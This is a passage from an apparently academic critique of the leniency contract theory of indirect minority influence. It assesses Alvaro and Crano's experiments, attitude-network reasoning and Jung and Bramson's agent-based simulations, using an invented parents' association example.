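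It is also strange for an agreement between people to control what they think in private. Courtesy explains why the mother doesn't argue with the father, and loyalty to the majority might explain why she doesn't side with him at a meeting, but neither explains why she shouldn't change her mind at home. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self definition defensive processing and influence*, suggest a reason that doesn't involve a bargain. They argue that concern about how one looks to others is only part of the pressure against agreeing with a minority. People's public and private answers probably both reflect a private wish not to be aligned with it.

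This could also explain indirect influence. Wood and colleagues call a measure indirect when people don't realise that their answer shows whether they accept or reject the message. For example, if a source blames corporations for pollution, a researcher might ask whether individuals are mainly to blame. Someone who wants to avoid siding with the source has no reason to be on guard when answering. The same would be true of a parent answering a question about spelling tests. Mugny and Pérez similarly suggest that direct influence is weak because agreeing openly would mean identifying with the minority.

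The wish to keep one's distance from a minority doesn't obviously explain why people responded favourably to an in-group minority and its message in Alvaro and Crano's 1996 study. Leniency may explain how people treat the arguments, while the wish not to be aligned with the minority explains why they reject the conclusion. Crano's group would then be right that people hear an in-group minority out leniently, but wrong that they reject its conclusion because of an implicit agreement that they won't have to change their view. Later research on metacognition, people's thoughts about their own thinking, offers another explanation of how people resist a minority.

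Researchers have measured how much people counterargue. In the 1997 experiment, Alvaro and Crano report that people counterargued rather little in response to the in-group minority. But when they restated the theory in 2017, they cited no measurement of the agreement that the minority will not prevail. They infer this agreement from the fact that people treat in-group dissenters kindly and don't adopt their position. Since the agreement is meant to explain this pattern, the pattern can't be independent evidence that the agreement exists.

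Mugny and Pérez had the same problem with their organizing principle, and they made progress by manipulating it. One could manipulate the contract too, by telling some parents that the father only wants a hearing and others that he has called a vote and might win it. If the parents' leniency depends on expecting him to lose, the second group should argue back and disparage him more than the first. If the second group is just as polite, the expectation that he will lose can't be what makes parents lenient.

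## How the message reaches attitudes it never mentioned

The parents leave the father's arguments unanswered, but that alone doesn't explain why they would think differently about spelling tests. The leniency contract also has to explain how attitudes are connected.

Alvaro and Crano take their account from research on memory. In 1975, Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus described memory as a network of ideas in which thinking of one idea partly activates the ideas linked to it, a process psychologists call spreading activation. Someone who has just thought of a fire engine, for example, will be a little quicker to think of the colour red. In an attitude network, the linked ideas are attitudes, and more activation spreads across stronger links. The father's speech activates a parent's attitude to homework, and some of that activation spreads to her attitudes to spelling tests, school uniform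 and anything else she associates with homework.

She doesn't have to know about the link. She might associate homework with spelling tests only because a strict teacher once insisted on both.

### From activation to a change of attitude

Activating a related attitude isn't enough to change it. A parent who thinks of spelling tests during the father's speech has no more reason to dislike them than before. Alvaro and Crano give two descriptions of what else happens. The first is that lenient, uncritical listening lets new information affect related attitudes. The second is that the message introduces a pressure to change, which people may express by changing their views on related issues. Alvaro and Crano may intend these as one idea, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions.

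The father's message may give a parent information that also applies to spelling tests. He has argued that tired children learn less, and once she has the tests in mind, she may notice that revising for them makes children tired too. If that is why her attitude to the tests changes, how firmly she defends homework shouldn't affect the change. Alternatively, she may feel pressure to concede something to his arguments. She won't concede anything on homework, so she gives way on an issue she cares less about. In that case, the more firmly she defends homework, the more her attitude to spelling tests should change.

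An explanation based on information is simpler, but it doesn't fit the issues in the 1997 experiment. It is hard to think of an argument for banning gay people from the military that also counts against gun control. So the model seems to need pressure of some kind. Jung and Bramson also describe pressure on related attitudes within the same "cognitive constellation", and they expect more change when the minority's argument is strong. But pressure is only a metaphor until someone can measure it separately from the change it is supposed to cause.

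### An illustration with numbers

The numbers and the rule in the example below are invented and are not Crano's. Suppose the parents rate homework, spelling tests, school uniform and after-school clubs from 0 to 100. The father's arguments put 10 points of downward pressure on attitudes to homework if nobody answers them. Each link between attitudes passes on pressure in proportion to its strength, so a link of 0.6 passes on 6 points.

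Links can also be negative. *A psychosocial network approach studying biomedical HIV prevention uptake* illustrates this kind of model with a network of condom use, fear of HIV and sexual pleasure, in which links can be positive or negative and differ in strength. In the parents' case, people who like homework may be less keen on after-school clubs, which compete for the same hours, so pressure against homework becomes pressure in favour of clubs.

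Finally, each attitude can absorb some pressure before it changes. The parents care a lot about homework, so that attitude absorbs up to 12 points of pressure. They care less about the other three, which absorb up to 2 points each.

| Attitude | Link to homework | Pressure | Absorbs up to | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | (focal attitude) | −10 | 12 | 0 |
| Spelling tests | +0.6 | −6 | 2 | −4 |
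| School uniform | +0.2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| After-school clubs | −0.3 | +3 | 2 | +1 |

The father changes nobody's mind about homework, but support for spelling tests falls by 4 points and support for clubs rises by 1. If the parents had argued back, as they might against the campaigner from another city, they might have cut the pressure from 10 points to 3. The pressure would then have been 1.8 points on spelling tests and 0.9 on clubs, and no attitude would have changed.

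This works only because the links pass on pressure to change. If they passed on change itself, the father would have had no effect, since attitudes to homework didn't change. This is a substantial assumption, because most people told that attitudes are linked would probably imagine that the links pass on change.

The example also leaves out the effect of the unchanged attitude, which a network would seem to require. If linked attitudes pull one another into line, a parent's unchanged attitude to homework should pull her attitude to spelling tests back towards where it was. Suppose this pull undoes a share of the change equal to the strength of the link. With a link of 0.6, support for spelling tests falls by 4 points, recovers 2.4, and ends up 1.6 points lower. With a stronger link of 0.9, it falls by 7 points but recovers 6.3, so the lasting change is smaller, at 0.7 points.

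Research on single attitudes gives some reason to take this seriously. *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (2017) treats a single attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviour about one object. It links strong attitudes to highly connected networks, which tend to change all at once or not at all because they are much more stable when their parts agree. If the same is true between attitudes, those most tightly linked to the attitude towards homework should not change while that attitude stays the same. Indirect influence would then be most likely to reach attitudes with moderately strong links to the disputed issue, rather than those closest to it.

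Alvaro and Crano could reply that linked attitudes influence each other, and they think a change in a related attitude may later change the focal one. But they can't assume that a strong link always means more indirect influence. They acknowledge that most research on attitude structure deals with the parts of a single attitude and that few people have studied links between apparently unrelated attitudes, so there is little evidence about which effect is stronger.

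### Drawing a map of attitudes

Alvaro and Crano tested these ideas in their 1997 paper with a preliminary study and three experiments. The paper's abstract gives the number of participants in each study and the effects they found, but no group sizes, means or effect sizes.

The preliminary study, with 408 participants, used multidimensional scaling to look for links among a set of attitudes. The method resembles drawing a map from a table of distances between cities. Researchers ask many people about many issues and calculate how strongly each pair of attitudes correlates. They treat a high correlation as a short distance, and a computer places the attitudes as points on a map in the arrangement that best fits all the distances. If support for homework correlates at 0.6 with support for spelling tests and at 0.1 with support for school trips, spelling tests will appear closer to homework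 than school trips will.

Such maps can mislead. They usually have only two or three dimensions, so they can't show every distance exactly, and two attitudes may appear close together partly because both are close to a third. The simplest version of the method also places attitudes with a strong negative correlation far apart, although they would have a strong link in a network. After-school clubs might be far from homework on the parents' map and still be affected by what the father says.

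Participants did not see attitudes to gun control and to gay people in the military as related, but the two were close together on the map and significantly correlated. Significance alone doesn't show that the correlation was strong. With 408 people, a correlation of about 0.1 is already significant, and at that size one attitude accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the other. The actual correlation may have been much higher.

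Still, the preliminary study was important because it gave Alvaro and Crano evidence of the link between the attitudes before they ran the experiments. Without such evidence, researchers who measure ten attitudes after a message and find that one has moved can easily persuade themselves that it must have been linked to the message.

### The three experiments

In Study 1, Alvaro and Crano gave 222 participants a message in favour of banning gay soldiers and attributed it to a majority, an in-group minority or an out-group minority. None of the three sources changed attitudes to the ban. But when the message came from the in-group minority, participants became less favourable to gun control, which the message hadn't mentioned. They also evaluated the in-group minority more positively than the other sources and counterargued its message less strongly. Both differences were significant at the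 5% level.

The leniency contract predicts this pattern, including the difference in counterarguing. But the pattern doesn't show that the lack of counterarguing caused the change, because participants who heard from the in-group minority differed from the rest in several ways. A better test would compare people within that group. If the lack of counterarguing caused the change, those who counterargued least should have changed most on gun control.

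It's also harder to show that an attitude didn't change than to show that one did. If the three groups were equal, each had 74 people. A comparison between two groups of that size would detect a difference of just under half a standard deviation about four times in five, and would often miss anything smaller. So the in-group minority may have had a small effect on attitudes to the ban. To show that it influenced attitudes to gun control more than attitudes to the ban, Alvaro and Crano would need to compare the two changes with each other, as well as comparing each with zero.

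The majority's failure to change participants' minds about the ban is more surprising, because the wider model predicts that majorities win the most agreement on questions of opinion. Participants apparently argued against the majority's message more than the in-group minority's. Perhaps they didn't believe that the message came from the majority. Alvaro and Crano describe the students as progressive, and a progressive student might doubt that most of the people around her wanted to ban gay soldiers.

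Study 2 swapped the issues. Its 78 participants received a message about gun control, and the related attitude was now the one towards gay people in the military. Alvaro and Crano report the same results as in Study 1. This answers the objection that attitudes to gun control changed in Study 1 only because people held them more weakly. If that were the reason, a message about gun control should have changed them too. Across the two studies, each attitude changed when it was the related one and resisted when it was the focal one, so being the subject of the message seems to protect an attitude.

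The result also suggests that the link between the two issues works in both directions, which a correlation can't show. The main reason for caution is that the study was small. If its three groups were equal, each had 26 people, enough to reliably detect only a large difference, about 0.8 of a standard deviation. Small studies that find an effect also tend to exaggerate it.

In Study 3, with 66 participants, a majority changed participants' focal attitude but not the related one when their group was under threat. This may explain why the majority in Study 1 failed, since nothing there threatened the group. But the result creates a difficulty for the attitude network. If a message that people reject can change a linked attitude, we would expect a message that they accept to change it at least as much. In the numerical example, it would be very odd for a majority to lower support for homework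 by 10 points without changing support for spelling tests at all.

People who side with a majority may not have thought much about its message. They may agree because the group is under threat and they want to stand with it, which would leave them with few arguments that could affect related attitudes. This explanation is close to Moscovici's view of compliance, and it seems plausible. If so, indirect influence requires people to think about the message, in addition to having linked attitudes and changing one of them. The amount of thinking may then explain the results better than who won and who lost.

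It's also doubtful that majorities generally lack indirect influence. In the meta-analysis that Wood and colleagues summarise, majorities had more influence than minorities on direct measures, but the two did not differ on indirect private measures. Not all of those indirect measures tested related attitudes in Crano's sense, but a study of 66 people is weak evidence against a result from many studies.

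### Whether a correlation is a link

In the preliminary study, participants who opposed gay soldiers also tended to oppose gun control. This is a correlation across people, but the model depends on thinking about one issue activating the other in a single person's mind. A correlation across people can exist without a matching link within each person. For example, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any given typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

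Suppose parents who favour homework also tend to favour spelling tests because going to a strict school makes people favour both. The two attitudes would then be correlated even if neither affected the other. If the father changed a mother's view of homework, he wouldn't have changed where she went to school, so there would be no reason to expect her view of spelling tests to change too.

Political attitudes are especially open to this explanation. *The structure of mass political belief systems* describes a standard view that related political beliefs reflect hidden differences between people. On this view, for example, right-wing beliefs come from cognitive and emotional rigidity. The paper argues that this view of the political spectrum is too simple and uses network analysis instead. *Intergroup attitudes and contact between Spanish and immigrant-background adolescents using network analysis*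 contrasts the same two approaches. Researchers have traditionally treated people's answers as signs of a hidden variable that explains their correlation, whereas a network approach treats the answers as separate things that affect one another.

Drawing attitudes as a network doesn't settle which approach is right, because a computer can draw lines between attitudes that share a common cause as well as between attitudes that influence each other. Attitudes toward gun control and gay soldiers, for example, could both come from people's general politics.

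*Extended Persuasion* (Bustos, Paredes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how misleading a correlation can be. The researchers asked 213 undergraduates to list either up to seven good things or up to seven bad things about the Mediterranean diet, and then to rate the diet. The students then rated overweight people in what appeared to be a separate study. Among students who had listed many thoughts, those who liked the diet more tended to have a lower opinion of overweight people, but there was no clear relationship among students who had listed few. The researchers conclude that indirect change depends on how much people think about a message.

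However, the experiment also tested this more directly, because the researchers had randomly assigned students to list good or bad things about the diet. This clearly affected what they thought of the diet. If the effect had spread, the two groups should also have differed in their opinion of overweight people. The difference wasn't significant (p = .117), and it was no clearer among students who had listed many thoughts. On the coding that the paper describes, it was also the opposite of what was expected, since students who had listed good things about the diet thought slightly better of overweight people. The correlation suggests a link between the two attitudes, but changing students' opinion of the diet did not reliably change their opinion of overweight people.

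In a further experiment, Bustos and colleagues asked people to remember either a short or a long number and gave them a message for or against coffee. They report more indirect change, this time in attitudes to chocolate, when people could think more. This fits the explanation of why the majority in Alvaro and Crano's Study 3 had no indirect influence. It fits less well with Gilbert's Spinozan account, in which distracted people should reject less of a message, so one might expect more of it to spread. The comparison isn't exact, because Bustos and colleagues study cases in which the focal attitude also changes.

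The objection about correlations doesn't refute Alvaro and Crano's 1997 results. They assigned messages to sources at random, so the correlation in the preliminary study isn't their only evidence that something changed attitudes to gun control. How this happened remains uncertain. The message may have affected attitudes to gun control through their link with the attitude it addressed, as Alvaro and Crano believe. But hearing conservative arguments from fellow students may also have made participants feel a little more conservative in general, or think that conservative opinions were more acceptable at their university. Their attitudes to gun control would then have changed because it is a conservative issue and nobody had made them wary of persuasion on it.

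### Evidence that would show a link

A study could tell these explanations apart by measuring several attitudes that vary in how closely they are linked to the focal one, including some conservative issues with little or no link to gay people in the military. If the message works through links, its effect should shrink as the links weaken. If it makes people more conservative in general, it should also affect the unlinked conservative issues. Measuring gun control alone can't distinguish these possibilities, however many people take part.

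Researchers could also measure activation in individuals by showing each participant a few words about one issue and testing whether she then judges the other more quickly. If the model is right, participants who show a stronger effect should later change their related attitude more.

Better still, researchers could create the link. They might repeatedly present two unrelated issues together to half the participants and separately to the rest. A few days later, they would give everyone the same message about one of the issues. If attitudes to the other issue changed only in those who had seen the pair together, neither a general ideology nor a shared upbringing could explain the change. The researchers would have to avoid suggesting that both issues were good or both bad when pairing them, since participants might then change their attitudes before seeing the message.

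There seems to be little research of this kind. *Tailored interventions into broad attitude networks towards the COVID-19 pandemic* calls research on attitude networks and change "sparse" and finds that work on how interventions affect whole networks is mostly lacking. The exceptions it describes are studies of treatments for depression and insomnia. Researchers included the treatment as a point in the network so they could separate its direct effects on some symptoms from its indirect effects on others. They could do the same with a dissenter's message if they randomly assigned who received it.

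The paper also describes a study in which Wicker, Nohlen and colleagues mapped consumers' attitudes to plastic, including their willingness to pay for sustainable alternatives. They aimed a message at the central point on the map most strongly connected to that willingness, and the message was effective at changing behaviour. So maps of attitudes can help people choose a target, even if the lines on them don't always represent causes. But this study aimed to influence one attitude in order to change something connected with it, whereas the leniency contract has to explain what happens when people refuse to change the attitude that the message is about.

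### Predicting which attitude will move

Alvaro and Crano write that a message affects related attitudes "in predictable ways". To predict the effect, they would need to know at least the direction and strength of each link between attitudes, and how firmly people hold the related attitude.

The content of a message is not enough to predict which way a related attitude will move. The message in Study 1 argued for a ban on gay soldiers, and it made people less favourable to gun control, which also restricts what people may do. Someone who inferred from the message that the government should be readier to prohibit things might have become more favourable to gun control. Alvaro and Crano call the change "message-consistent", but it is consistent only because opposition to gay soldiers and opposition to gun control tend to go together among conservatives. Predicting the direction therefore depends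 on knowing this correlation, and the study of the Mediterranean diet suggests that relying on it is risky.

Jung and Bramson's simulation avoids the question of which related attitude will change by giving each simulated person only one. Each person has a focal attitude and a related attitude, both either 0 or 1, and the program treats them as consistent when they match. When a person disagrees with a local minority member whose own attitudes match, the program changes the person's related attitude to the minority member's position on the focal issue, so the direction of change is also fixed in advance. This is a reasonable way to find out what would follow if the theory were true, but it can't help predict whether parents who hear about homework will change their minds about spelling tests or about school uniform.

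The map must also be based on the people who will hear the message. *Climate change belief systems across political groups in the United States* examines how belief networks vary within and between political groups, and cites earlier findings that politically informed people tend to have more densely connected beliefs than people with little interest in politics. The structure of a network can affect how quickly a change in one belief spreads, and whether it reaches all the other beliefs or only some. A map based on students may therefore give the wrong prediction for their parents, and an average map may be wrong for most individuals.

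Even if the map is good, people may hold a related attitude too firmly for it to move, or they may notice the connection and defend that attitude too. Before the father spoke, a researcher testing the model on the parents' association would need to survey the parents, record how much they cared about each issue, and write down which attitudes should change and in which direction. If the researcher predicted that support for spelling tests would fall and support for after-school clubs would rise, a fall in both would count against the prediction, even though the father would have had some indirect influence.

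## How change may return to the original issue and spread through a group

Suppose a mother goes home from the meeting still in favour of homework but less keen on spelling tests. If her two attitudes used to fit together, they now fit less well. Cognitive rebalancing is the adjustment that restores the fit. Her attitude to the tests may return to what it was, so that the father's speech has no lasting effect. Or it may stay changed and her attitude to homework may shift to match, so that a few weeks later she has doubts about homework too. On this account, delayed focal change happens in the second way.

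The second outcome needs explaining, since the mother's firmer attitude to homework might pull the weaker one back. Alvaro and Crano say focal change follows if the indirect change is "sizeable". Jung and Bramson describe indirect changes that accumulate, which could also mean many small changes in different attitudes.

The invented numbers from the last section illustrate why the size or number of related changes would matter. If support for the tests falls by 4 points, the link of 0.6 passes only 2.4 points of pressure back to the attitude toward homework, well below the 12 it can absorb without changing. For that attitude to change, support for the tests would have to fall by more than 20 points, or six attitudes with equally strong links would each have to fall by 4.

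The mother could also keep her view of homework, either by living with the mismatch, as people often do, or by deciding that tests and homework have little to do with each other.

Rebalancing alone doesn't explain the delay either. If activation spreads through an attitude network in moments, the mother could rebalance on her way home. Perhaps she feels the mismatch only when she next thinks about both issues together, such as when her son has a test and a worksheet on the same evening. If so, researchers should be able to shorten the delay by asking people about both issues the next day.

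### The evidence for a delayed effect

The main evidence comes from Crano and Chen's 1998 research. According to Jung and Bramson's summary, indirect change was associated with delayed change on the original issue when an in-group minority had presented a strong message. Alvaro and Crano cite the same research when they say that the indirect change must be large for this to happen. The two conditions probably overlap, since strong arguments should produce larger indirect changes. Neither summary rules out delayed change after a weak message or a small indirect change.

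The link between the two changes is a correlation. Researchers can randomly assign who reads a strong message, but not whose related attitude shifts in response. The people who shifted most may have thought hardest about the message or been more open to it from the start, and either could also have led them to change their minds on the focal issue later.

The arguments may also have changed the focal attitude directly, but slowly. A parent might forget that the father said tired children learn less, but still remember the claim. The same arguments would then have changed both attitudes, without either change causing the other. Jung and Bramson seem right to acknowledge that the role of cognitive rebalancing "remains a conjecture".

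A better test would change parents' attitudes to spelling tests without the father's speech. Researchers could, for example, show some parents evidence that weekly tests don't improve spelling, then ask all the parents about homework a month later. If support for homework fell only among those who saw the evidence, the change in one attitude would have caused the change in the other. If it didn't fall, rebalancing would be a much less likely explanation of delayed change.

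Prislin (2022) points out in *Minority Influence: An Agenda for Study of Social Change* that most research on social influence measures people's reactions only once. Few studies could therefore have detected a delayed effect on the focal issue.

### A simulated population

Even if individuals change their minds in this way, a minority's view may not spread. The father might eventually persuade one mother, but her friends might then change her mind back. Laboratory experiments are too short, and their groups too small, to show what would happen over many such encounters.

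Jung and Bramson therefore turned the theory into an agent-based model, a program in which many simulated people follow the same simple rules and affect one another. In 1991, Serge Galam and Moscovici had modelled attitude change in groups, but their model did not include indirect influence. Jung and Bramson presented their first version in 2016 and published a fuller one with Crano in 2018.

The model has 1,600 agents on a 40 by 40 grid that wraps round at the edges, so every agent has eight neighbours. Jung and Bramson represent each agent's two attitudes as a colour, yellow or blue, and a shape, circle or square. In the parents example, blue agents would favour homework and yellow ones would oppose it, while squares would favour spelling tests and circles would oppose them. In the model, blue squares and yellow circles count as consistent, while blue circles and yellow squares count as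 mismatched.

At the start, a randomly chosen 1% of agents hold the new view and are yellow. Half of all agents, also chosen at random, are circles, and the rest are squares. In each step, every agent picks one neighbour as a possible source of influence and one of the two attitudes as the focal one. If the two agree on that attitude, neither influence rule applies. If they disagree, the program counts how many of the agent's eight neighbours share the source's position.

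- Under the majority rule, if most of the neighbours share it, the agent adopts the source's position on the focal attitude.
- Under the minority rule, if only a minority share it, the agent keeps its focal attitude. If the source is consistent, the agent moves its other attitude towards the source's position.
- Under the rebalancing rule, which comes last, any agent with mismatched attitudes picks one of them at random and changes it to match the other.

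A blue square has five blue squares and three yellow circles around it. It happens to pick one of the yellow circles, and colour as the focal attitude. They disagree, and yellow is the minority colour among the neighbours, so the agent stays blue but becomes a circle. In the parents' terms, a mother has listened to an opponent of homework and still supports homework, but has turned against spelling tests. The agent then rebalances. Half the time it becomes a square again and ends the step as it began. Otherwise it turns yellow, which means the mother now opposes both homework and spelling tests.

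The program treats every neighbour as a member of the agent's in-group, so the simulation can't test whether in-group minorities have more influence than out-group ones. It also leaves out differences in argument quality, threats to the group and counterarguing. Agents are always lenient towards a consistent minority. The simulation can therefore show what would follow if everyone behaved as the leniency contract describes, but it provides no evidence that people do behave that way.

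### The six combinations of rules

The table shows the outcomes when Jung and Bramson ran the majority rule, the minority rule and both together, each with and without rebalancing. The outcomes for the majority rule alone follow from the rules, because agents only move towards the prevailing view around them and few have yellow majorities nearby.

| Influence rules | Without rebalancing | With rebalancing |
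|---|---|---|
| Minority only | About half yellow, with agents changing constantly | Half yellow circles and half blue squares, eventually in stripes |
| Majority only | Blue wins, but shapes need not match | Blue wins |
| Both | All blue squares | All yellow circles or all blue squares |

With the minority rule alone, the new view always spreads from 1% to about half of the agents. It stops there because the rule favours whichever position is less common in a neighbourhood, and neither is less common when the split is even. Jung and Bramson conclude that indirect influence can make an obscure idea popular but can't make it prevail.

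This result is less informative than it seems. An agent that follows the minority rule as described keeps its own position on one issue and adopts the source's opposing position on the other, so it always ends up mismatched. Mismatched agents can't exert minority influence, and with the other two rules switched off, nothing would make them consistent again. Eventually no agent could influence another, and yellow would stay rare.

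The constant change in the results makes sense if the program flips the second attitude, whatever it was before. But then a parent who liked homework and already disliked spelling tests would start to like the tests after hearing the father oppose both. A blue circle could also turn yellow after meeting a blue square, although neither opposed homework. If the program works this way, yellow reaches one half mostly because repeated flipping mixes any population, so the result is little evidence of whether minorities win people over.

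When the majority rule is added without rebalancing, the new view quickly disappears. Every agent ends up as a blue square, which surprised Jung and Bramson because nothing in this version requires agents to be consistent. They explain that only consistent agents exert minority influence, which puts indirect pressure on shape. They suggest that a minority may help make a society's beliefs coherent even though its own view dies out.

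With all three rules, the new view can win, although it often doesn't. The runs are so volatile that one colour can reach 99.8% of the population and still lose. Every run would eventually end with all the agents alike, but some would take hundreds of thousands of steps, so Jung and Bramson stopped the runs at 10,000. They take these results to support Crano's conjecture that indirect influence together with rebalancing can produce social change despite majority influence.

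### How 1% becomes a quarter

Jung and Bramson concede that the 1% figure is "a bit misleading", because the rebalancing rule enlarges the minority in the first step. About half the blue circles resolve their mismatch by turning yellow, which adds an average of 24.25% of the agents to the minority.

The rules give the same figure. The simulation starts with 16 yellow agents and 1,584 blue ones. In the first step, about half of the yellow agents pick colour as the focal attitude, and nearly all of those meet a blue neighbour and conform. This leaves about 8 yellow agents, half of them circles and half squares. Of the 1,592 blue agents, about 796 are circles. Rebalancing then turns half of these blue circles, 398 agents, yellow. The 4 yellow circles and 2 of the 4 yellow squares stay yellow. The total is 404 yellow agents, or 25.25%, an increase of 24.25 percentage points.

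This increase comes from rebalancing, not from the minority. If nobody had held the new view at the start, there would have been 800 blue circles, and rebalancing would have turned about 400 of them yellow, taking the new view from 0% to 25%. The original 16 dissenters account for only about a quarter of a percentage point.

The new view gets started because half the agents were set up as circles. In the parents' terms, almost everyone favours homework, but half already oppose spelling tests, and the program treats these two opinions as inconsistent. Half of the parents who hold both then stop favouring homework before the father has had any effect on them. In some societies, people may already hold many opinions that fit a new idea better than the old one, but that is very different from a few dissenters facing a majority with settled and consistent views.

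### Why the minority wins about a quarter of the time

The rules also let us estimate how often the new view should win. After the first step, perfect rebalancing has made every agent consistent, so any two agents either agree on everything or disagree on everything. When an agent picks a neighbour it disagrees with, it changes its focal attitude under the majority rule and its other attitude under the minority rule. Either way, its attitudes no longer match, and the random choice in the rebalancing rule gives it a one-in-two chance of adopting both of the neighbour's attitudes.

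So it makes no difference whether the neighbour belonged to a local majority or minority. The blue square with three yellow neighbours has a 3 in 8 chance of picking one of them and then a 1 in 2 chance of converting, or 3 in 16 overall. Each yellow neighbour adds 1 in 16, so with five the chance would be 5 in 16. Mathematicians call this kind of process, in which people occasionally copy a random neighbour, a voter model.

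In such a process, neither view has an advantage beyond its current numbers. Leaving aside neighbourhoods split four against four, any two neighbours who disagree are equally likely to convert each other, so the average share of yellow agents over many runs stays at about 25%. Every run would eventually end either all yellow or with no yellow agents, so yellow should win about 25% of runs.

Jung and Bramson's results fit this well. The new view won more runs as its initial share grew, in a roughly linear relationship, and its share after the first step was a reasonable but imperfect guide to how often it won. Jung and Bramson describe the three rules together as an "unbiased propagation mechanism". The results were almost the same whether the first yellow agents were scattered or clustered, and whether each agent had 3 neighbours or 26, as we would expect if agents are in effect copying neighbours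 at random.

The headline claim should therefore be much weaker. The simulation shows that a view held by a quarter of the agents wins about a quarter of the time. A fair test of a 1% minority would start with 16 yellow circles among 1,584 blue squares, so that the first round of rebalancing doesn't create new dissenters. By the same reasoning, the new view would win about one run in a hundred.

That is still better than the minority would do under the majority rule alone. Together, minority influence and rebalancing remove the majority's extra power and leave it only the advantage of being larger. This result supports part of Crano's conjecture, but it falls far short of giving a small group of dissenters a method they could expect to work.

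### How much depends on perfect rebalancing

The result also depends on agents resolving their mismatches almost every time. When Jung and Bramson made rebalancing slightly less likely, the new view succeeded in a much smaller share of runs. They take this as support for the theory's claim that rebalancing is a key process.

The rules may explain the sharp fall. A mismatched neighbour can exert influence as part of a majority but not as part of a minority, so every agent left with a mismatch weakens only the minority side.

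This is awkward for the leniency contract, because the theory's typical listener rejects the message but changes her mind about something related, which makes her mismatched in the simulation's terms. The minority view does best in the simulation when nobody stays mismatched for longer than a single step. Experiments such as Alvaro and Crano's 1997 study measured attitudes after the message and found people mismatched. If people often stay that way for weeks, as they must if delayed change takes weeks, the version with imperfect rebalancing is more realistic, and the minority view does much worse in that version.

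The 2018 version also varied how often agents gave up their older attitude rather than their newer one. If they always kept the older one, social change was impossible, but a chance as low as 5% of keeping the newer one was enough for the other results to hold. The program applies the same bias toward older attitudes to agents whom the majority has just influenced, so it slows both sides equally. Real people might keep an old attitude when a minority challenges it and drop it easily when the majority does. The 5% result therefore doesn't establish that a strongly held focal attitude needs to change only occasionally, a finding that would encourage Crano's group.

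Social change was still possible when the agents updated one at a time, but it was much less frequent than when they all updated at once. Updating one at a time seems more realistic, because people in a real group don't all reconsider their opinions at the same moment.

"Social change" has also meant different things in different versions of the model. In 2016 the main measure required every agent to adopt the new view, although Jung and Bramson also recorded partial change. *Indirect Minority Influence Model* (Jung, 2026), the page that accompanies the code for the 2018 version, defines it as the initial minority opinion becoming the majority position. A view that reaches 60% of agents and then disappears would count as social change only under the second definition.

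### Networks, random change and leniency

In 2021 Jung, Bramson and Crano, with Scott Page and John Miller, published a study that replaced the single grid with many kinds of network and made leniency a matter of degree. According to the *Supplementary Online Materials for Cultural Drift, Indirect Minority Influence, Network Structure*, each agent has some probability of listening to a consistent in-group minority and changing a related attitude to the minority's position. This probability, called the "leniency threshold", varies from 0 to 1. The new view starts with 20% of the agents rather than a tiny minority.

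In a group of 20 agents, all connected to one another, nothing changed when leniency was below 0.50. Above that level, the new view spread gradually, then the group fluctuated slightly around the new balance. In networks of 200 agents with a few well-connected hubs, the tipping point was between about 0.50 and 0.55. So for the new view to spread in these simulations, agents had to give way on a related attitude in at least about half of the encounters where they could.

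The number of connections mattered more when the agents formed a ring and interacted only with their nearest neighbours. The tipping point was a leniency of 0.55 with eight or sixteen neighbours each, and 0.65 with four. With only two, the supplement's example of social change uses a leniency of 0.95. This qualifies the earlier finding that the size of the in-group made no difference. A father who talks only to the parents on either side of him may need much more lenient listeners than one who talks to the whole association.

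The shape of the network also affected where the dissenters ended up. On sparse rings, they formed clusters that could last a long time, merge or split, and the population sometimes divided into two separate camps. In the sparsest hub networks, the new view spread through the hubs and then to the agents connected to them. In better-connected hub networks, the two views tended to settle at about equal numbers and mix without forming camps.

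In the supplement, social change has occurred once the new view has at least as many supporters as the old one. A tipping point in this study is therefore the level of leniency at which the new view can match the old one in support, without necessarily replacing it. In the well-connected hub networks, both views usually survived when leniency was high.

The study also examined cultural drift, in which agents sometimes change a focal attitude at random. This too could make a new view as common as the old one. The tipping point was an error rate of 0.10 in the sparsest hub network and 0.70 in the best-connected one. So the spread of a minority view through a real population doesn't by itself show that people were lenient towards its supporters. The pattern over time might help distinguish drift from leniency, at least in small groups. Among the 20 fully connected agents, drift produced rapid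 swings, whereas leniency produced gradual change.

Some of the networks contained separate communities, with 5% to 30% of connections running between them. The study's list of parameters has only one leniency value, which suggests that agents were as lenient toward other communities as toward their own. To test the effect of an in-group advantage, the researchers could, for example, set leniency at 0.6 within communities and 0.2 between them, and see whether a view that wins in one community spreads to the others.

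CoMSES Net's *An Agent-Based Model of Indirect Minority Influence on Social Change*, an entry in an online library of simulations, says that the 2021 model "validates" how indirect minority influence can lead to social change. This is true only in the sense that change follows from the model's assumptions. To validate the model in the usual sense, researchers would have to measure how lenient the members of real groups are, use this to predict which groups will change, and check whether they do.

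### Minorities of expertise

In 2025 Jung and Timothy Gulden applied the idea to innovation at work. They modelled how quickly an organisation adapts when its market changes abruptly, with workers whose expertise differs from their colleagues' as the minorities. According to the summary on CoMSES Net, adaptation was fastest with medium cultural tolerance (0.6) and low consistency (0.05). CoMSES Net has not reviewed the model's code.

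Jung and Gulden sought to explain why studies conflict on whether tolerant cultures are more innovative. They argue that the same process can produce either pattern, depending on the settings. The best level of tolerance was below the highest. For the leniency contract, this suggests that a group could be too willing to adopt its dissenters' ideas, as well as too unwilling.

The low figure for consistency is more surprising. Moscovici thought a minority had to be consistent to have any influence, and in the earlier simulations the new view did best when agents always brought their attitudes into line. If consistency means something similar here, an organisation may adapt faster when its members can adopt one new idea without revising everything connected with it.

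The two results may be compatible, because the models define success differently. In the earlier models, success means that a new view spreads, whether or not it is a good one, while in the innovation model it means that an organisation adjusts to an external change. If a parents' association dropped homework because of the father's speech, that would count as a success in the earlier models even if the children then learned less.

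## What independent tests and competing explanations show

The simulations show what would follow if people behaved as the leniency contract describes. We need experiments to test whether they do, preferably run by researchers who didn't devise the theory. Such experiments support fairly well the idea that minorities have more influence on indirect measures than on direct ones, but they give much less support to the idea that leniency towards in-group dissenters is the reason. One experiment that closely followed Alvaro and Crano's 1997 method found no indirect influence.

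### What 97 experiments can show

In 1994, Wendy Wood and her colleagues combined the results of 97 experiments on minority influence. They reported that people who heard from a minority agreed with it more than people who heard no message. The effect was small to moderate, and similar whether people answered in public or in private. It was significantly larger on indirect measures.

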